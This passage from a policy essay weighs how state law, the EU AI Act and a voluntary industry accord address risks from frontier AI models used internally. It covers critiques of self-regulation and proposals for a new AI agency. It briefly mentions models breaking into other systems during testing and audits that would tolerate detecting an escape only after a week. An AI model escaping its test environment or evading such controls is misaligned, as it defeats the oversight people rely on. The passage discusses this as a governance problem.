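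SB 53 covers some of this, since large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it sets no standard for secure test environments. The AI Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, which could give Anthropic and OpenAI a defense. However, the Act also calls on developers of the riskiest models to manage dangers throughout a model's life. The Accord describes the problem most directly, by asking companies to stop models from breaking into other systems, but it is the hardest of the three to enforce.

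Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord lets companies decide how far their own oversight should go. This objection applies especially to the audits. If a company's standard requires it to detect an escape within a week, an auditor can truthfully report that the control works, even though a week is far too long. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler wants some way to ensure that developers' decisions serve the public. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* argued in 2024 that without enforceable common standards, companies would cut corners to keep up with one another.

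Others think self-regulation deserves a chance. City Journal calls it the best prospect for sensible measures, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the voluntary commitment in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions open. The Accord acknowledges that its measures may eventually belong in law. Companies can revise their standards in weeks, and their engineers know the models best. These are good reasons to let companies help write the standards, but they do not answer Wheeler's objection that nobody outside the companies can reject a standard that is too low.

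Ramzanali and Lenhart think even a binding law on frontier developers would be incomplete, because Congress failed for decades to regulate data brokers, cloud computing, search engines and app stores, all of which AI companies now use. They call the result "regulatory debt", after "technical debt", software engineers' term for hasty shortcuts that make later work harder. They want a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data.

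Ramzanali and Lenhart also examine a compromise proposed by Demis Hassabis, an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman and Musk praised the idea, while Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI body without such laws or government oversight would have much less authority.

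Ramzanali and Lenhart's larger plan could take too long. Congress has failed for years to agree on a privacy law, so a frontier safety law that had to wait for privacy and competition reform might never pass. They accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now. Congress could pass those rules first, give an existing agency the power to set security standards for tests, and leave the states free to protect children and consumers.
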